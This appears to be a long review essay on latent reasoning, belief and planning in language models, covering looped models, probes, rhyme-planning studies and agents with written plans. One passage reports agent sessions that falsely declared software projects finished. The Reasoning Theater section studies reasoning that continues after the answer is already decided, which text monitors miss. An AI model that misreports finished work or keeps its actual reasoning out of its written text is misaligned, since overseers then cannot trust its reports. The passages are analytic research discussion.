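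*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) used more balanced blends, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Asked for the color of each blend in a set like this, models gave 99.5% of their probability to the color of the largest part, when they should have divided it among the colors of all the parts. Untrained networks of the same design preserved the blends much better, and larger trained models generally preserved them worse than smaller ones. Training to predict one definite token at a time apparently teaches a model to treat a blended input as a single token.

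Backour also proved that a blend would usually not last even if the network preserved it perfectly. Let u be the difference between the shares of two options, so that u is 0.2 for a blend of 60% and 40%. If the model has no overall preference for either option, the difference after the next step is

tanh(Lu/2)

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 and L measures how differently the two options affect what comes next. If L is greater than 2, the larger share grows, and if L is less than 2, the shares become equal:

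| Step | Shares when L = 4 | Shares when L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| 1 | 69% and 31% | 55% and 45% |
| 2 | 82% and 18% | 52% and 48% |
| 3 | 93% and 7% | 51% and 49% |

In both columns, the model loses the original 60/40 split. In the two models that Backour measured, L was mostly above 2, so one option soon dominated. The formula applies to blends of tokens but not to Coconut, which feeds the top layer's vector back into the model without converting it to probabilities.

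### Results at equal cost

Ouro's two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. With four loops, they match ordinary models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. This saves memory but not necessarily computation. Four loops take about four times as much computation per token as one, so the smaller model uses roughly as much as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared looped models, which run some of their layers repeatedly, with ordinary ones at equal training compute. They trained 116 small models and found that running a set of layers r times helped as much as giving those layers r^0.46 times as many parameters. Four loops are therefore equivalent to 1.9 times the parameters, but they quadruple the computation in those layers. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted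 text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

Predicting text tests knowledge as much as it tests reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work which found that looped models know fewer facts than ordinary models with the same computing budget, but do as well or better on reasoning benchmarks. The Ouro researchers similarly found that looping helped a model combine facts but not store them.

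Latent Thought Flow beats other latent methods. Using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it solved 37.1% of a set of school mathematics problems in an average of 3.3 latent steps, while Coconut solved 20.5% in six. Zou and colleagues report only 15.7% for written steps in the same paper, but they describe that baseline as prompting, so comparing it with a model trained on the task isn't fair. GPT-2, a much smaller model, scored 42.9% after Hao and colleagues trained it to write its steps, using training problems from the same source. Differences in the setup might explain some of this gap, but these results don't show that latent steps now work better than written ones.

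### What theorems say about text and vectors

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares how many steps a model needs when it reasons in text and when it reasons in latent steps. A model that adds eight numbers in text, writing one sum at a time, needs seven steps. With latent steps, it can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which takes three steps. In general, the number of latent steps depends on the longest chain of operations that rely on each other, while the number of written steps depends on the total number of operations.

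The class TCᵏ extends TC⁰ from earlier to circuits whose depth grows like (log n)ᵏ, where n is the length of the problem. The number of gates is still polynomial in n. The formal result is that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ with about (log n)ᵏ latent steps, but at most those in TCᵏ⁻¹ with the same number of written steps. With this many steps, it can therefore solve more problems if the steps are latent, provided that the two classes differ, as most theorists believe. The network may have to get wider as n grows.

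In experiments with small trained networks, a looped model evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a text model reached 82.5% after 64 steps. When the task was to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, the looped model reached 99% after six loops and the text model 100% after 64 steps. Comparing loops with steps somewhat overstates the advantage of looping, because each loop recomputes every position, whereas a written step computes only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a step nevertheless take a similar amount of time on modern hardware.

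Xu and Sato cite earlier work showing that a looped transformer can reproduce any chain of thought that doesn't use random sampling, in the same number of steps. So in principle, vectors can replace text for all such reasoning. Sampling makes a difference in problems such as estimating how many ways a map can be colored so that no neighbors match. A text model can try many random colorings and write down the results. Xu and Sato prove that latent steps can't match this for some counting problems, assuming that randomness makes approximate counting easier. Many theorists suspect that randomness doesn't help. The proof also assumes that latent steps are deterministic, so it doesn't cover Latent Thought Flow.

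### What sampling a token provides

A sampled token commits the model to one option. This can be a handicap, as with the dead end at R, but it also keeps later steps consistent. Suppose a number x is either 2 or 10. A vector that averages the two represents 6, and the square of 6 is 36, which is wrong in both cases. To reason about both, the network has to keep them in separate directions, which takes up space in the vector. In experiments by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, width mattered more than depth. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, a wide one with two layers reached 96% and a narrow one with 12 layers reached 72%. A text model can instead work through x = 2 and then x = 10 with the same small network.

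Tokens also keep small numerical errors from building up. In a chain of vectors, an error that grew by 10% per step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. A network can learn to correct its own vectors, as the filter in the street example does, but in text the correction is automatic.

Text has its clearest advantage in training. People have written a great many explanations, and a transformer can learn from every token in one at once because the correct next token is already known. No such examples exist for latent vectors. Coconut has to compute its latent steps one after another during training. Without the written solutions and the staged schedule, its score on GSM8k fell to 14.4%, lower than a model trained on answers alone. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes latent-thinking models as fragile and hard to optimize, and mentions a report that training a recurrent model can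 take as much computation as training an ordinary one ten times larger. Ouro avoids part of the problem by learning from ordinary text, so it also relies on tokens.

Random exploration, by contrast, doesn't depend on tokens. When Zou and colleagues sampled ten chains of vectors per problem, average accuracy on three datasets rose from 59.7% to 62.1%. Sampling several written solutions helps in a similar way.

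Finally, tokens leave a record that people and programs can use. Researchers can sometimes read a latent vector by converting it to word probabilities, and Hao and colleagues found intermediate results of calculations this way. But Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors lay far from the embeddings of ordinary words, and the test has to be repeated for each model. An agent's scaffold needs an exact command to run a tool, and a person who approves a plan needs to read it. The reasoning between these commands and plans could be latent, but the commands and plans themselves would still have to be discrete.

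### Latent reasoning in late 2026

The largest publicly described models trained from the start for latent reasoning are still small. Schwethelm and colleagues name the looped models Ouro and Huginn, which have up to about 3 billion parameters. Despite its size, Ouro was trained on an industrial scale, with 7.7 trillion tokens. The Coconut and Latent Thought Flow experiments instead fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters.

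At least one leading laboratory's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a form of latent reasoning by looping its layers. It probably still relies on tokens for long calculations because of the limits on hidden depth described earlier.

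## Which level holds the system's beliefs?

A model that can reason in vectors can reach a conclusion before it writes one, so its text may not reflect what its activations already encode. For example, a model might write that it still has to work out an answer when a researcher can already predict from its activations which answer it will give. Whether the model believes that answer yet depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

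### Three accounts of belief

Suppose a user tells a model that she has a meeting in Leeds on Tuesday morning, and the model later suggests a train on Monday evening. Does the model believe the meeting is on Tuesday? *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the main philosophical accounts of belief and applies them to language models.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On this view, the model believes that the meeting is on Tuesday if something inside it represents that fact and helps produce the suggestion about the train. Representationalists would usually look for that state in the activations, because a forward pass has to turn the text into activations before it can use it. But the word "Tuesday" in the text also represents the day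 and affects the suggestion, so they could count it as part of the belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) locates beliefs in the text using a related idea from David Lewis, that a belief is whatever state plays the role everyday psychology gives to beliefs, because developers design a language agent's written notes to play that role.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. To have such a belief, the model would have to suggest the Monday train, answer "Tuesday" when someone asks, and object if the user tried to book for Wednesday. This view favors attributing the belief to the whole system, because a network without any text to continue doesn't behave at all.

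Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. Beliefs and desires must be attributed together, since the Monday train makes sense only if the model believes the meeting is on Tuesday and wants the user to be on time. This view is close to Newell's knowledge level, where knowledge has no location, and it also favors attributing beliefs to the system as a whole.

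Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Coding agents make long plans and revise them when a test fails, and beliefs about the code easily explain this. But a small change to the prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to explain everything it does with one set of beliefs.

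People also believe many things they aren't currently thinking about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's activations encode its active beliefs and its weights encode the inactive ones. The belief that Paris is the capital of France would then be in the weights while the model answers a question about cooking. The belief about the meeting in Leeds doesn't fit this scheme well, because the weights didn't change when the user mentioned the meeting, and the system only has to keep the token stream between forward passes. A belief acquired in conversation therefore needs both levels, since it is stored as text and becomes active again when the network processes that text.

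### What a probe would have to find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Finding a concept with a probe is not enough to identify a belief. As Chalmers points out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know whether the system treats a statement as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

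Many theories of mental content require both information and use. A state carries information about something if the two reliably occur together, and the system uses the state if it affects later processing in a fitting way. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates the difference with grammar. A probe may detect from a model's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the model starts producing the wrong verb form.

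The best-known example of both is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. However, a complex enough probe might have learned the rules itself and computed the board from a record of the moves. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the color of a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The lists of moves never describe the board, so if the network has beliefs about the board, they are in its activations. According to Millière and Buckner, later work found that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb rather than one consistent method.

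Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state usually tracks the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to know the facts.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for a sentence, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences.
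- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

In earlier work, the researchers had tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When negated sentences were added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general.

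An intervention can also produce something that falls short of a belief. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found a middle layer of the model GPT-J that was important for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and retrained that layer to produce "Rome". The model then gave advice consistent with the change, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But when they asked it to complete "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have thought of it. The edit passes a test of use but does badly on coherence, which gives some support to Stich's view that networks have no separate part for each belief.

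### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when reasoning models settle on an answer. They used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

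- An *attention probe* took the activations at one layer for all the tokens so far, gave more weight to some positions than others, and predicted the answer. The researchers trained these probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA without further training.
- With *forced answering*, they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A *monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which option the model was heading for. It could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one.

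On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B as soon as the prompt ended, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

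On GPQA, all three methods did poorly at first and improved gradually. The researchers summarized the contrast by comparing how steeply the accuracy of each method rose:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

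These numbers are differences in slope, averaged over twenty sections of the text. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the whole text and the monitor's from 40% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, and the difference is 0.4. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, each addition to the text raised the accuracy of both methods by almost the same amount, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS shows the same contrast more weakly. A value near zero doesn't mean that the two methods were equally accurate, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would also score zero. On GPQA, the probes and forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor.

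Smaller models depended more on writing. The best probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the whole text, was 88% for DeepSeek-R1 but 55% for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. For the small version, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half of the reasoning.

The researchers also looked at turning points, where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses had about 2 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one is much weaker than that.

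The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and it varied with the size of the shift and the number of steps the researchers chose. These results therefore don't show whether the activations change before the text or after it.

Since the probes' confidence closely matched how often they were right, at least for DeepSeek-R1, a program could use it to stop the reasoning early. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.)

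### From decodable to believed

Boppana and colleagues call the decoded answer the model's belief. But they trained the probe to predict the answer the model would eventually give, and we can often predict a decision before it is made. If a friend always orders fish, you can predict her order before she opens the menu.

Answers to easy questions are predictable in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 usually gets these questions right, so anyone who knows the subject could predict most of its answers from the questions alone. The monitor might have been able to do this too, but its instructions were not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. So some of the gap on MMLU comes from the monitor's instructions and doesn't show that the model was hiding a conclusion.

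The probe might also compute part of the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers trained another probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance. This is a weak control, because random labels contain no pattern to learn, so that probe would fail even if the real one computed part of the answer. The MMLU probes also had some success on GPQA without retraining, which is better evidence against this possibility. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time reached only 32% on MMLU, so the model doesn't seem to keep its answer in the same form at every position.

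Forced answering avoids this problem because the network itself produces the answer. It shows what the model would say if asked at that moment, which is a large part of what a dispositionalist means by belief. But the demand for an answer also changes the situation, and the network may compute its choice only when it has to give one, as a person might when pressed.

To show that the model uses the decoded state, researchers would have to change that state, for instance so that the probe reads C instead of B, and see whether the model then chooses C. Boppana and colleagues didn't try this. The effect could be modest. Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate results at filler dots, and when they copied these results into another problem, the answer rarely changed.

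The edits by Scalena and colleagues are better evidence that models settle on an answer partway through. But the text after that point isn't necessarily a performance. Someone who adds up a bill and then checks it already has a belief about the total, and sometimes the check changes it. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in this way on a programming question about Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer for Python 2 rose to 90%, and stopping there would have kept the mistake, but at step 38 the model corrected the version and changed its answer.

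Even a successful intervention would not settle whether the state was a belief. The probe only distinguishes four letters, so it would predict B whether the model chose B because it took B to be true or because the user seemed to prefer B. To tell these cases apart, researchers could use Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and check, for example, whether the model also rejects the negation of B and relies on B when it answers a different question.

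Likewise, a model can write something without believing it. When it writes "suppose the customer has a dock", it may not treat "the customer has a dock" as true. Chalmers would like a *thought log*, a running list of everything a system believes, wants or supposes. A chain of thought looks like one because it consists of sentences, but it leaves out a great deal and can misstate the model's reasons. A statement in the text counts as a belief only if the system goes on to act as if it were true, and the same test applies to a state in the activations.

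It is therefore often best to attribute a belief to the whole system rather than to one of its levels. In the Leeds example, the text preserves the date, the activations relate it to train times, and the program books the ticket. Asking which of them believes that the meeting is on Tuesday is a little like asking which part of a person believes it. Different beliefs still depend on different levels. Othello-GPT's information about the board appears only in its activations, while a model's record of a long calculation may depend almost entirely on what it has written. When the levels conflict, as in the "New World Order" example, the three accounts of belief also lead to different conclusions. A representationalist would want to know whether the decoded state has any effect. A dispositionalist could say that the model partly believes B, since it would answer B if asked but otherwise continues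 to compare the options. An interpretationist might say that the model believes B and keeps comparing the options to be thorough.

### Whose belief is it?

If a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the model will write that the Earth is flat, even though it may have an internal state that marks this as false. The text and activations would then disagree because the text expresses the character's beliefs, while the activations may contain the network's own information. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two similar explanations of why models behave so differently from one conversation to the next. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess would have no interest in the poem another was writing. Or a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

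In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we interact with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the alternatives Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual copy of the model. Congdon finds the search for a physical location interesting but thinks it is a dead end, and would rather settle whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

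The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any believer lasts through a conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that a data center in Vancouver may process one step and a data center in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Giving each doctor a full transcript of the earlier appointments doesn't make them the same doctor.

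Keeling and Street reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of a model are functionally identical. This is a good reply because the location of the computer makes no difference to the text. They acknowledge that it works less well when a company sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

Keeling and Street's main answer is that the character was never inside the network. They compare a conversation with a model to a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen who can't stand bards. The queen's opinions needn't be Roberta's, and the other player helps to create the queen by responding to her. They argue that a user and a model likewise create a character together, each predicting what the other thinks. They regard the character as real because attributing beliefs to it lets people predict the conversation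 much better. They liken it to a glider in the Game of Life, a pattern that moves across a grid although none of the grid's cells move.

This argument is interpretationist, so it will persuade only those who accept that useful explanations are enough for belief. It is compatible with a representationalist claim about the network, because the flat-Earth character can believe one thing while the network represents another. We need the character's belief to predict the next reply, and the network's representation to predict what happens when the user ends the game. But the account fits chatbots better than agents. When a model works alone on a software project, no user helps create a character, so the beliefs that explain its work would have to belong to the model, its text and its scaffold.

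## Which level holds the system's plans?

An agent that works alone on a software project needs plans as well as beliefs, and some of those plans have to last for days. Like a belief, a plan might be in the activations, in the text or only in the system as a whole. But a plan has a more specific function than a belief, so it is easier to say what would count as finding one.

### What a plan does

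In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles what he will do on Sunday. It also gives him a new problem, how to get to the airport, and limits the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet a friend then, so he has to choose between a cab and a bus. When the time comes, the intention normally makes him set off. Until then he doesn't keep asking himself whether to go, though he would reconsider if he learned that he couldn't. Constantly reconsidering would take too much time and upset other plans that depend on this one.

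A prediction has none of these effects. If you predict that you will miss a train, you don't start looking for ways to miss it.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores the plans it has adopted separately from the recipes it merely knows. One component proposes ways of carrying out a plan, and a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans. An override lets the agent consider a conflicting option if it looks important enough. The plans are easy to locate in this design, but researchers have to search for them in a language model.

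### A rhyme word chosen before the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether it chose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, the researchers used another network that breaks activations into features, each of which tends to be active for a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

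When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, since the comparison with "like" was gone. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the edit worked only at the line break. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

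In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in English and another to turn the description back into a vector. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description for the line break, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. One resulting line ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

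The rhyme word has some of the features of a plan in Bratman's sense, because it guides the steps that lead to it. It is less clear that the model has settled on a word at the line break, since "rabbit" and "habit" are both active there. The model may not be committed until it writes "like a", which fits "rabbit" much better than "habit". These experiments also don't show whether the model would keep to its choice for good reasons. The vectors at the line break can't change once the model has computed them, so they last whether or not the choice still makes sense.

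### How far ahead, and in which models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning inside a network. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). It isn't enough for a probe to predict the later word from the network's activations. If a model is listing the even numbers, a probe could probably predict several of them in advance, but the model doesn't need a plan to list them.

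The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the planned noun influenced the choice of article. The evidence from couplets was weaker. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the second, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than those in the original line did. The models usually seemed to use the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second.

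Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations for a new line. The model then tended to use the new rhyme. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the last word again. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme in unaltered couplets, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place in their test, so the model could still get the rhyme from it, which may have hidden a small effect.

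Maar and colleagues could make this change at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect in only two. This matters because the last word is what the model has to rhyme with. If an edit makes "brick" look like a word that rhymes with "pain", even a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment will choose one that fits "pain". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the two positions separately, by copying activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In all the larger models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used what was there:

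| Model | Study | Where the researchers changed the activations | How often the intended rhyme or word appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Line break | About 50%, in one couplet |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ma and Rui | Line break | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Ma and Rui | Line break | Almost never |
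| Qwen-3 14B | Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | About 40% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since some experiments targeted one word and others any word with the right sound. But model size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

All of these plans cover a single line of verse, and a rhyme is an unusually clear target. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting the token eight places ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for more general plans in 2,000 stories by four models. They classified each event by whether it changed a character's state of mind, a relationship or the outside world. Their probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did, but their advantage over predictors that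 used only the preceding text was clear only for the next event. Most of this apparent foresight could therefore be what a reader would guess from the preceding text.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly short horizon in chains of thought. When a model had to work out whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, a probe could predict the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. However, this shows only that the model didn't know the answer in advance. It could still have had a plan for finding the answer, as someone counting votes does before knowing the result.

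A model's activations may also carry information about a future action without amounting to a decision to take it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to find paths represent the route they take and also correct routes they don't take, which it compared with unrelated decoys. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, warns that a probe might identify such an untaken route from the prompt or by eliminating the chosen one. When one of these shortcuts was blocked, Sion's own probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations predicted fairly well how firmly the agent favored one next action, but changing the activations at that point didn't reliably make the agent take the action the researchers intended.

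### Plans written as sentences

In 2023, Park and colleagues put 25 language agents in a simulated town. A program stored each agent's observations as sentences. It periodically had the model draw more general conclusions from them, called reflections, and stored those too. Each day the model wrote a rough plan, then divided it into hours and finally into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stored these plans in the same memory and retrieved them, along with other relevant sentences, when the agent had to act. If something unexpected happened, the model could generate a reaction and rewrite the rest of the plan.

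The researchers gave the agents plans because a model that only had to say what a character would do at a given moment might send him to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but without a plan, nothing limits him to one lunch. The agents also illustrated Bratman's distinction between wanting and intending. One of them invited 12 others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

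Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such agents have beliefs and desires. They think the case is especially clear on the representationalist account, because the sentences in an agent's memory plainly have content and their presence there "plays a direct causal role" in what the agent does. The argument extends naturally to plans, and a written plan can closely fit Bratman's description. For example, it can settle that the party is at five, leave open who buys the decorations, and rule out a trip at that hour.

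Current agents rely on written plans for much longer tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers described one arrangement for building software. In the first session, the model expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 in one example, and marks them all as failing. Each later session starts with an empty context window, reads the list and a progress file, and works on one feature. Without such a list, a later session sometimes saw that much of the work was done and declared the project finished. The engineers also told the model to change only whether a feature passes, and they stored the list in a file format that the model was less likely to rewrite. The agent therefore avoids revising its plan needlessly partly because of the instructions and the format.

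*Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes agents trained to write down what would probably happen if they followed a plan and how likely the plan is to succeed. The agents' text therefore contains both the plan and its evaluation.

The effect of editing a plan depends on what else the model can read. If someone edits the plan file between sessions to mark an unfinished feature as passing, the model will probably skip that feature in the next session unless it tests it again. If someone changes the file during a session, the old version is still in the token stream, and the model has to work out which version to follow. Losing the file is also worse between sessions, because the model would have to reconstruct the plan from the request and the unfinished code.

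### Otto's notebook

A sentence in a file, such as "test the login page next", can arguably be an agent's plan if the agent will reliably find it and act on it at the right moment. The sentence has no effect until a forward pass turns it into activations, so one might object that the plan exists only then. But Bratman intends to fly on Sunday even while he is asleep, because the intention will guide him when he needs it.

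Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Their reason is that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. They also suggest, less confidently, that to count as believing the information, he must have accepted it earlier.

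By these standards, a plan in the context window is a better candidate than Otto's notebook, because the whole window is available to every forward pass without a lookup. A plan in a file is a weaker candidate if the model has to decide to open it. Trust varies in both cases. Von Recum and colleagues found that models often reject false statements inserted into their reasoning.

One reply to Clark and Chalmers is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and then learns the address by reading. This fits an agent that keeps its plan in a file quite well, since the agent may have to run a command to read it. It fits text in the context window badly, because the model doesn't look that text up in a separate step. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue more generally that something can influence thinking without being part of it, and that marks in a notebook mean something only because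 people have agreed on their meaning. The second point is less damaging for a model's own written plan if experiments show that the model uses the words according to their meaning. The first still applies, and showing that the plan has effects isn't enough to answer it.

The case for text is stronger than the case for Otto's notebook, because Otto would still know who he was talking to and what he was trying to do without his notebook, while a network without its token stream has no record of the task. Any description of the system that explains what the agent does tomorrow has to include the written plan, whether or not we call that plan part of a mind.

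### Does it depend on the time scale?

The evidence so far suggests that short plans are in the activations and long ones in the text. The planned rhymes last for one line, while a feature list can guide work for days. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), a model's activations predicted its later output much less well the further ahead that output was. The predictions improved as more of the model's own output was in the context, so even plans in the activations may depend on text to become definite.

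A plan in the activations can last as long as the text it was computed from stays in the window, because the model can still use the early vectors. It is lost when a new session starts or the scaffold replaces the old text with a summary, unless the model can form it again from what remains. A written plan can survive both, and several copies of a model can share it. Short plans can be written too, like the inserted decision to leave Einstein off a list.

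A model might also behave consistently for days without storing a plan at either level. Its weights may lead it to the same design each morning when it is given the same request, so it resumes the work as if it had remembered a plan. To tell these cases apart, researchers could delete the written plan but keep the request and the code. If the model continued as before, the written plan would not be what kept its work consistent. If they instead changed the written plan and the model followed the new version through several sessions, it would be acting on the plan in the text.
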